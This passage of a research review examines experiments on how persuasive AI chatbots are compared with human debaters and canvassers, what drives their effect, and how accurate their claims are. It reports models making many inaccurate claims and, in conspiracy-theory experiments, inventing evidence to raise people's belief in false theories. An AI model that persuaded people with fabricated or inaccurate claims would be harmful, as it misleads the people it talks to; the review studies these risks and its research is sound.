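The coached debaters' gap of 4.1 points is best compared with the 6.0-point gap in the debaters' first experiment, because each figure compares debaters with AI conversations from the same experiment. The original gap of 4.6 points instead used the AI's average across all three attitude experiments. Coaching may therefore have closed about a third of the gap, but it may also have done nothing, because the design can't separate the effect of coaching from that of extra practice.

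The other approach was to slow the AI down. Human debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. Over six turns, the AI would write nearly 1,800 words and a human about 320.

Delaying the AI's replies was simple, but the models didn't keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day to make the overall average come out right. If E is the average they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's limit was

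(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose they wanted an average of 50 words, and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of conversations. The new limit for the remaining conversations would be (50 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or about 43 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Gap to full-speed AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
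| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The debaters' claim counts in this table are estimates calculated from the reported rise of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent. The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a plausible difference of less than two points either way. AI's advantage over the best human group therefore depended on writing more, writing faster or both. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

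### What the claim counts explain

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI wins because it fits more claims into a conversation. They compared 13 sets of conversations, such as those with the elite debaters or with one AI model, and found that the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in average persuasive effect. The pattern was about as strong among the human groups alone as among the AI groups alone. In an analysis that left out the slowed AI, AI and human persuaders who made the same number of claims were about equally persuasive.

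Slowing the AI cut about 12 points, on a 100-point scale, from persuadees' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only six or seven points, and the slowed AI seemed more human to them.

But nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and longer messages contain not only more claims but also more explanation and more answers to what the persuadee just said. Within a conversation, persuasion may also have partly caused the higher number of claims, because persuadees could leave after the second turn and those who were starting to agree may have stayed to hear more. An 89 percent fit between 13 averages is also much easier to get than the same fit between thousands of individuals, because averaging removes most of the differences between people.

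The slowed AI is a problem for this explanation. It made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4.5 for the coached debaters, yet it only tied with them. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points, so if only the number of claims mattered, going from 4.5 to 12 should have brought a similar gain. Either the debaters must have made up for their fewer claims in some other way, or the slowed AI's long delays must have made it less persuasive. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, although that difference could be due to chance.

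Earlier contests don't settle why AI persuaders win. The successful version of GPT-4 in Salvi and colleagues' debates wrote less than its human opponents, so it can't have won by length alone. The quiz study linked the AI's advantage to words expressing total certainty, but the AI persuaders in the 2026 contest used fewer of those words than people did and still won.

If the number of claims does matter, it could be because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Accuracy seems to matter less, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

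Human persuaders said that in 71 percent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI outperformed them by six points.

### Donations to Save the Children

People can change a survey answer without giving up any money. In the fourth experiment, however, persuadees received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The model was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

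Compared with people in the control chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Part of this difference came from a six-percentage-point increase in the share of people who gave anything, but most of it came from donors giving more each.

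The persuadees also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, although one might expect professional fundraisers to score higher on both. But people who had just donated may have rated whoever asked them more favourably.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, objects that donations of fractions of a pound may not be good evidence about real giving. The fundraising record supports him, since the firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and those people gave their own money rather than part of a bonus they had just received. The canvassers in the experiment were also typing, which isn't how they usually work. The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends beyond opinion surveys to a real choice about a small sum, but a charity deciding whether to replace its canvassers would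 need a trial with ordinary donors.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the persuadees again. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months).

| | Right after the conversation | At follow-up | Plausible range at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
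| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared. The remaining effect was small, but it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes, most of a year earlier. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, the researchers gave people a new £1 and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

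Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted, but the argument doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. We can't tell from the data whether those were real changes of mind that wore off or partly politeness to a partner who had just made a great effort.

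The follow-up counts against the worry that AI's long, fast messages work by giving people no time to think. If they did, their effect might be expected to fade faster than that of slower human messages. But AI messages kept about 14 percent of their effect and human messages kept about 5 percent, although the human figure is so uncertain that the two could be equal.

With a decay like this, a conversation the day before an election could have several times the effect of one the previous winter. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but people might also learn to discount the AI, as the quiz takers did. The contest didn't include repeated conversations with the same persuader about the same issue.

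### The conditions that favoured AI

The contests took place in typed text, and the software blocked copying and pasting for everyone so that human persuaders couldn't paste in text from a chatbot. This also stopped the debaters from pasting in answers they had written during their eight hours of research. They couldn't start typing until the other person had replied.

These rules matter more than they would in most experiments because AI's advantage turned out to be length and speed. A campaign worker with a folder of good 300-word answers could send one in a few seconds. This might close much of the gap, or the worker might choose the wrong answer half the time, but nobody has tested it. The contest shows only that people who have to write every message from scratch can't keep up.

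Speaking would also help human persuaders, since people talk much faster than they type. It is less clear whether being seen and heard would help them in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive listening over video didn't make people more persuasive.

The persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were strangers. Much political persuasion happens between friends, relatives and colleagues, who know what the other person cares about and may already have that person's trust. A champion debater typing anonymously to someone on a survey website has neither advantage. Experienced salespeople or politicians might also have done better than the groups in the contest.

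The persuadees had signed up for paid surveys at about £12 an hour, and many took part several times. AI still led when the researchers looked only at first sessions. In two of the experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with human persuaders than with AI, but AI stayed ahead even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people. These checks strengthen the comparison between AI and humans, but they don't show how persuasive either would be with people who weren't paid to stay. Such people may leave sooner when a persuader writes 300 words at a time rather than 50.

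Finally, AI and the debaters never argued against each other. Each persuadee heard one side from one persuader, and nobody pointed out weak claims or missing facts. An opponent could attack any claim in a list of 37, and a good debater would need only a few of them to be wrong. In the staged debates that Belluzzo and colleagues organised, where experienced debaters could answer back, an older model won only about half the time. The models that won the 2026 contest are much stronger and might well win such debates too, but that contest didn't test this.

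## Experiments on what makes an AI persuasive

The 2026 contest did not establish exactly why AI persuaders did so well. One way to find out is to study AI persuaders alone and vary the AI, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025).

The experiments gathered 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most of them then chatted with one of 19 language models that argued for it. The 707 statements ranged from housing to national security and included both left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes.

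Software randomly chose each person's model, its training, its persuasion strategy and whether it received personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Effect without it | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.60 |
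| Ten times as much computation in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Asking for facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.26 |

Conversation made the largest difference. For GPT-4o, the difference was 2.94 points, which is 48 percent of 6.1, not the 41 percent the paper gives. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift.

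### Model size and training

Larger models were more persuasive, but each further gain takes far more computation than the last. If a tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points, a hundredfold increase adds only 3.19.

The trend was clearest among open models, which anyone can download and retrain, because Hackenburg and his co-authors gave them all the same final training. A tenfold increase added 1.83 points among these models and 0.32 points among commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, where the gain could easily be chance. Commercial developers do their own post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text, and that training can matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI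 had changed, so they can't say which part of the new training was responsible.

Researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In the method that worked, a second model learned from past conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuader then drafted several replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, the same as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations added 0.26 points, which could be chance.

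Choosing among draft replies helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. Still, a model evidently doesn't have to be one of the largest to be persuasive.

### Why personal data added so little

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a common worry, that an AI will persuade people by learning about each of them and exploiting what it knows. They tried three methods of personalization. The simplest gave the model the person's first rating and their written explanation of it. The other two trained the model on conversations labelled with that information and with details such as age, education and political party. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point.

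Earlier results conflict, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads matched to readers' personalities were more persuasive than other ads. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 wrote for individual users were no more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored messages or, unlike the *Science* study, for interaction.

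Sample size probably explains some of this. Suppose people's second ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after researchers adjust for the first ratings. An experiment would then need about 19,000 people in each of two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4 debates had 900 participants in total, enough to detect only a much larger benefit from personal data.

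The studies also differed in what they tested. Simchon and colleagues matched ads to personality, whereas most of the others used demographic or political details, which may reveal less about what will convince someone. An ad can't respond to its reader, so any tailoring has to happen in advance. In a conversation, a person's replies soon reveal their views, so even a model with no personal data can tailor its arguments to them. The 0.43 points are therefore the added benefit of having personal data beforehand, beyond what the model learns from the conversation.

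### Facts, stories and listening

Each persuader in the *Science* study was prompted to use one of eight strategies. Five of these were providing plenty of facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, showing that other people agreed, and borrowing techniques from parliamentary debate. Another was "deep canvassing", a technique from door-to-door campaigning, in which the model asked about the person's views at length before arguing. One prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose, and the last was just an instruction to be as persuasive as it could.

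Asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the plain request. The second-best strategy beat the plain request by 1.37 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than giving no strategy.

The experiment shows which instructions worked best for these models in typed conversations of about nine minutes, so people may still persuade well by listening or appealing to values. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI may be at a disadvantage with these strategies, for instance if people doubt its empathy. Deep canvassing also takes up part of a short conversation before the arguments start.

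### What ten more claims would predict

To see why facts helped, the team used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in the conversations. On a sample, its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other strategies.

Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive. The correlation was 0.76 in Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint and 0.77 in the final paper. The plausible range in the final paper runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the direction is fairly clear but the strength is uncertain. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (range 0.23 to 0.38).

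Suppose a model makes six claims in a conversation and has an effect of 9 points. If it made ten more, the slope would predict

9 + 10 × 0.30 = 12 points

or between 11.3 and 12.8 points, using the ends of the range.

The study's most persuasive conversations fit this pattern fairly well. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, training, strategy and personal data. These averaged 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 overall. The slope predicts that 16.9 extra claims would add 5.1 points, and the actual effect was 6.5 points higher than the overall effect (15.9 compared with 9.4). Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points. These conversations also contained a larger share of inaccurate claims.

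But as in the 2026 contest, the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, so the slope may not measure the effect of claims alone. They did randomly assign the strategies, but a model told to use facts may also choose stronger arguments and ask fewer questions. To isolate the effect of the number of claims, researchers would have to give people the same argument with more or fewer supporting facts.

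The slope also has to level off, if only because the scale stops at 100. The 2026 contest suggests that this happens well before scores reach that limit. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the full-speed AI about 37. At a constant slope, that difference would have produced a gap of 7.5 points. The actual gap was 4.2 points, even though the full-speed AI also had the advantage of answering at once.

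In a simple model of levelling off, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same number of points. Going from 12 to 37 claims is about 1.6 doublings, so a gain of 4.2 points is about 2.6 points per doubling. The table applies this rate to ten extra claims at two starting points.

| Claims | 0.30 points per claim | 2.6 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 16 | +3.0 | +3.7 |
| From 27 to 37 | +3.0 | +1.2 |

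The second column is only a rough fit to two averages, but it is more realistic because the first few facts may include the strongest ones, and a reader may be skimming by the thirtieth.

### Taking the facts away

If facts help an AI persuade people, it should be less persuasive without them. Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same day as the *Science* study. They randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

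The American experiment had 2,306 participants and took place about two months before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of conventional advertisements in the two previous elections. The chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, although a co-author, Gabriela Czarnek, gives this figure as 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

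The shifts were much larger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025 than among Americans. Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. One likely reason is that Americans already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Effects also reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, which fits this explanation.

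In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that Lin and colleagues analysed 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations. Supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Chatbots were also more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

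Lin and colleagues then stopped the chatbots from using facts. According to Science in Poland, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland, which implies a drop in Poland from about 10 points to little more than 2.

These movements don't necessarily change votes. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Lisa Argyle, who led the study of tailored messages above, says a chatbot "shifts how warmly you feel" about the opposing candidate but doesn't change your view of your own candidate.

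Stopping a chatbot from using facts also changes the rest of the conversation. A voter who asks what a candidate would do about rents and gets no specifics may think the chatbot is being evasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate more of these features. They asked 1,290 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Each group got a different version of the conversation.

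| Version | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI instructed to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI instructed not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, which removed both evidence and reasoned argument, was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version, GPT-4 used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. Because evidence and reasoning were removed together, the result doesn't show which matters more.

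Short replies halved the number of words and cut the claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, belief would be expected to fall by about 2.6 points less than in the standard version. Instead, it fell by an estimated 2.7 points more, with a plausible range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, which just excludes the predicted value.

A simple count of the claims can mislead, perhaps because about a quarter of them were background facts that did nothing to settle whether the theory was true, such as that John F. Kennedy and Lee Harvey Oswald were taken to the same hospital. When GPT-4 had to be brief, it mostly cut friendly remarks and rhetoric and kept its rebuttals. The right fact may matter more than a large number of facts, at least for conspiracy theories, where one piece of evidence can sometimes refute the main claim. A single fact rarely settles a policy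 question such as whether to subsidize preschool, so the number of supporting claims may matter more there.

In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message that addressed the person's own reasons. It reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for an unrelated chat. In the *Science* study, a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The single message may have come closer to a conversation in Costello's experiment because participants had already written down their reasons, so the model could answer them without asking.

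### From opinions to signatures

Facts seem less useful when the goal is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. A model tried to persuade each person to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

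The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, people also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

Prompting the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was not the best way to get people to sign a petition. In the first experiment, this prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, yet it increased signing by about the same amount as they did (roughly 12 points, compared with 13). In the second experiment, it was again among the best at changing opinions, but it came last of eight strategies on signing.

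| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model could combine all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person through increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Provide facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

The researchers explain this by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation. Opinions moved most among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. A supporter of electoral reform doesn't need more evidence but may never have got round to signing anything. Concrete plans and small commitments, unlike a list of facts, address that problem.

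This explanation makes sense, and it means the two sets of findings don't really conflict. But the evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.18. With eight points, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The first experiment compared 15 conditions and found a correlation of 0.05, which could plausibly be as high as 0.55. A moderate link between changing someone's mind and getting them to act would fit both results.

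Even using facts, the weakest strategy, got 16 more people in every 100 to sign. But signing a petition takes a minute, so these results may not apply to joining a campaign or spending a Saturday canvassing.

### The missing test of retrieval

None of these experiments tests whether an AI is more persuasive with evidence it has looked up than with evidence it recalls. Lin and colleagues' chatbot could apparently search the web, but they only compared persuasion with and without facts. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their version without evidence removed facts, citations and precision at once.

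A proper test of whether retrieval persuades people through better facts or through visible citations would need four versions of the same persuader. Two would argue from retrieved passages and two from memory, and one of each pair would show its sources. All four should make about the same number of claims in about the same number of words. Both retrieval versions should do well if looking things up provides better facts, while both versions that show sources should do well if people are impressed by citations. Finding real sources for the claims a model recalled from memory would be the hard part, since some of those claims would be wrong.

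No experiment of this kind seems to have appeared by December 2026, but a few results address parts of the question. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, messages that GPT-4o scored higher for use of credible sources and expert opinion were associated with larger falls in belief, even among messages with similar amounts of evidence. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that people moved further towards the truth when a chatbot cited sources with different political leanings than when all its sources leaned the same way. However, sources were not randomly assigned in either case. For example, questions on which left-wing and right-wing outlets agree may be easier to settle, which could explain the second result.

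He and Liu (2025) report the closest randomised test in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*. They had 394 Americans use an AI search assistant to write a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. The assistant always searched the web, but it hid its sources from one group and showed them to four others in different formats. Only a sidebar showing each source next to the relevant text increased people's agreement with the proposition.

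That result is weak. The analysis included eight estimates related to agreement, and if they were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one looking significant by luck. The sidebar estimate also seems to apply to conversations with no citations, because the analysis has a separate term for the number of citations. That term would cancel the sidebar's effect at around 32 citations, although it could also be due to chance.

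The assistant also wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and every group received retrieved information, so the experiment didn't test recall. Participants rarely checked sources, clicking on one less than once on average in every format. If citations do make an AI more persuasive, they may therefore do so whether or not the cited page supports the claim.

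## Fact-checks of AI arguments and tests of whether people notice errors

People who rarely open a chatbot's sources have to judge its claims by how they sound. Researchers have counted how many of an AI persuader's claims are false and tested whether people notice the false ones.

### How one model checks another

In the *Science* study of 19 language models, GPT-4o listed 466,769 fact-checkable claims. That was too many for people to check, so Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search. It looked up each claim, rated it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and gave a short justification with links to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

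To test this method, two professional fact-checkers rated the accuracy of 198 of the messages. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84, with a plausible range from 0.79 to 0.88.

That is close agreement, but it probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose messages with accuracy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and it is easier to tell a mostly false message from a mostly true one than to rank two that are mostly true. All 198 messages also came from one model. The correlation could also be high even if the checking model were too lenient. Suppose the fact-checkers rate three messages 20, 50 and 80, and the checking model rates them 40, 60 and 80. The correlation is 1, but the checking model puts two messages above 50 and the fact-checkers put only one.

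A harder test gave worse results. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged. The models had to choose PolitiFact's verdict from six options, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". One model was a search-enabled GPT-4o of the kind used in the *Science* study. Standard models without search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure where 1 means every verdict matched. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. Models with search also cited mostly left-leaning sources, which might affect how they rate political claims.

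Scores rose as high as 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the result mostly shows that a model can copy the verdict once it has the right article.

These results are broadly compatible with the correlation of 0.84, because matching one of six verdicts is harder than deciding roughly how accurate a message is. PolitiFact also tends to check disputed claims, while a persuader makes many routine ones as well. Automated checking therefore seems good enough to compare accuracy across thousands of conversations, but not to settle whether a particular disputed claim is true.

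### More facts, more errors

In the *Science* study, the average claim scored 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and 81 percent of claims counted as accurate. Accuracy fell when Hackenburg and colleagues told the most persuasive models to use facts and evidence, the strategy that persuaded people most.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other strategies |
|---|---|---|
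| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The same instruction also raised the number of claims GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than ten to more than 25. If we round these to ten and 25, a person would read about 15.5 accurate claims and 9.5 inaccurate ones with the instruction, compared with 7.8 and 2.2 without it. On these estimates, the instruction about doubled the number of accurate claims and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones.

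Newer models weren't always more accurate. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate about 13 percentage points more often than those of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. Claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate 12.5 points less often than those by the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. In the study's 500 most persuasive conversations, 29.7 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent on average.

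Models can be persuasive without being less accurate, though. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same. In the 2026 contest with human experts, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

### By-product or cause

The most persuasive models may make more false claims because false claims persuade better. Or the errors may be a by-product of having to produce many facts, because a model runs out of ones it knows well. Hackenburg and colleagues tested these explanations in two ways.

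First, they told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become more persuasive. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. This is a weak test because the instruction added, on average, only half an inaccurate claim to a conversation with 20 claims.

Second, they compared all the conditions in each experiment using an equation of this form:

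change in opinion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

Here b is the change associated with one more accurate claim, and c is the extra change if that claim is inaccurate. If false claims persuaded better than true ones, c would be positive, but the researchers found no clear sign of this in any of the experiments.

The result suggests that errors are a by-product, but not that they are harmless. If c is zero, an inaccurate claim moves opinion by b, as much as an accurate one does. A model that dropped its false claims without replacing them would then become less persuasive.

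The 2026 contest supports the same conclusion. The total number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

People also did not seem to notice the errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and persuadees' suspicion of lying. The question about lying might miss people who thought their partner was honestly mistaken, but the correlation would probably be stronger if people were catching many of the errors.

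### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most political motions have true arguments on both sides, so they are a poor test of whether it is easier to convince people of something true than of something false. Researchers call that difference a truth advantage. Conspiracy theories are a better test because most of them are false.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that talking to a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted through a two-month follow-up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could increase such beliefs just as easily. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A model then argued for or against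 the theory. An automated check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true.

The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in three of the experiments and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the other.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
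| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models could invent evidence, arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. GPT-4o raised and lowered belief by about the same amount, while some newer models raised it more and others lowered it more. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was told to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after GPT-4o offered fabricated evidence.

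Of the three newer models in the table, Gemini made the largest share of false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the finding that false claims are not especially persuasive.

In the first experiment, large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, which the averages do not show. Of the people whom the model argued out of a theory, 16 percent moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those it argued into one. Still, participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more. This may be because they had chosen theories they already found partly believable, so a model that argued against the theory was also questioning their judgement.

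After the AI promoted a theory, participants read that it might have deceived them, then talked to another copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the AI promoted the theory. The person who believed in the chemical spraying went from 99 percent belief to 10 percent. Conditions for the correction were close to ideal, because it came immediately and the correcting model had the whole conversation and the instructions behind it. Someone misled by a chatbot outside an experiment may never learn that they were misled.

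The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds but left the effect of arguing against one about the same. Part of the reduction came from the 15 percent of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of that of standard GPT-4o without the instruction. These comparisons are between experiments with separately recruited participants, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, though the difference is large.

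Taking away the false claims made the model much less persuasive here, but this may still be consistent with the finding that falsehood is only a by-product. A model arguing about preschool subsidies can find plenty of true claims for either side, so it loses little persuasiveness by giving up the false ones. There are fewer true claims in favour of a false theory, so a model arguing for one may need false claims even if they persuade no better than true ones.

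The fourth experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which argued for the theories in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, even though its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. It more often argued against them, and as a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was meant to convince. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied 88 to 97 percent of the time, so anyone who wanted to mislead people could have used one of those instead.

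Costello and colleagues did find a large truth advantage in what people were willing to post. After the models argued against a theory, the share of participants who said they would post publicly in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, the share rose by only about 9 points with each model, and either rise could be due to chance. People may be more careful with a public statement than with a private belief. But these were mock posts, so participants did not risk their reputations.

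### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

Participants in most persuasion experiments talk to a persuader once. With more experience, they might learn which advisers to ignore. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. After answering them all, each participant discussed five with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record, and the fifth tested how much the participant trusted it.

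In the third of four experiments, some of the 420 students saw the correct answer after each question and the others didn't. The fifth question was one each student had answered correctly with high confidence (95 percent on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of those who talked to an AI adviser switched to the wrong answer.

| | Adviser right in the first four conversations | Adviser wrong in the first four conversations |
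|---|---|---|
| Saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Didn't see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

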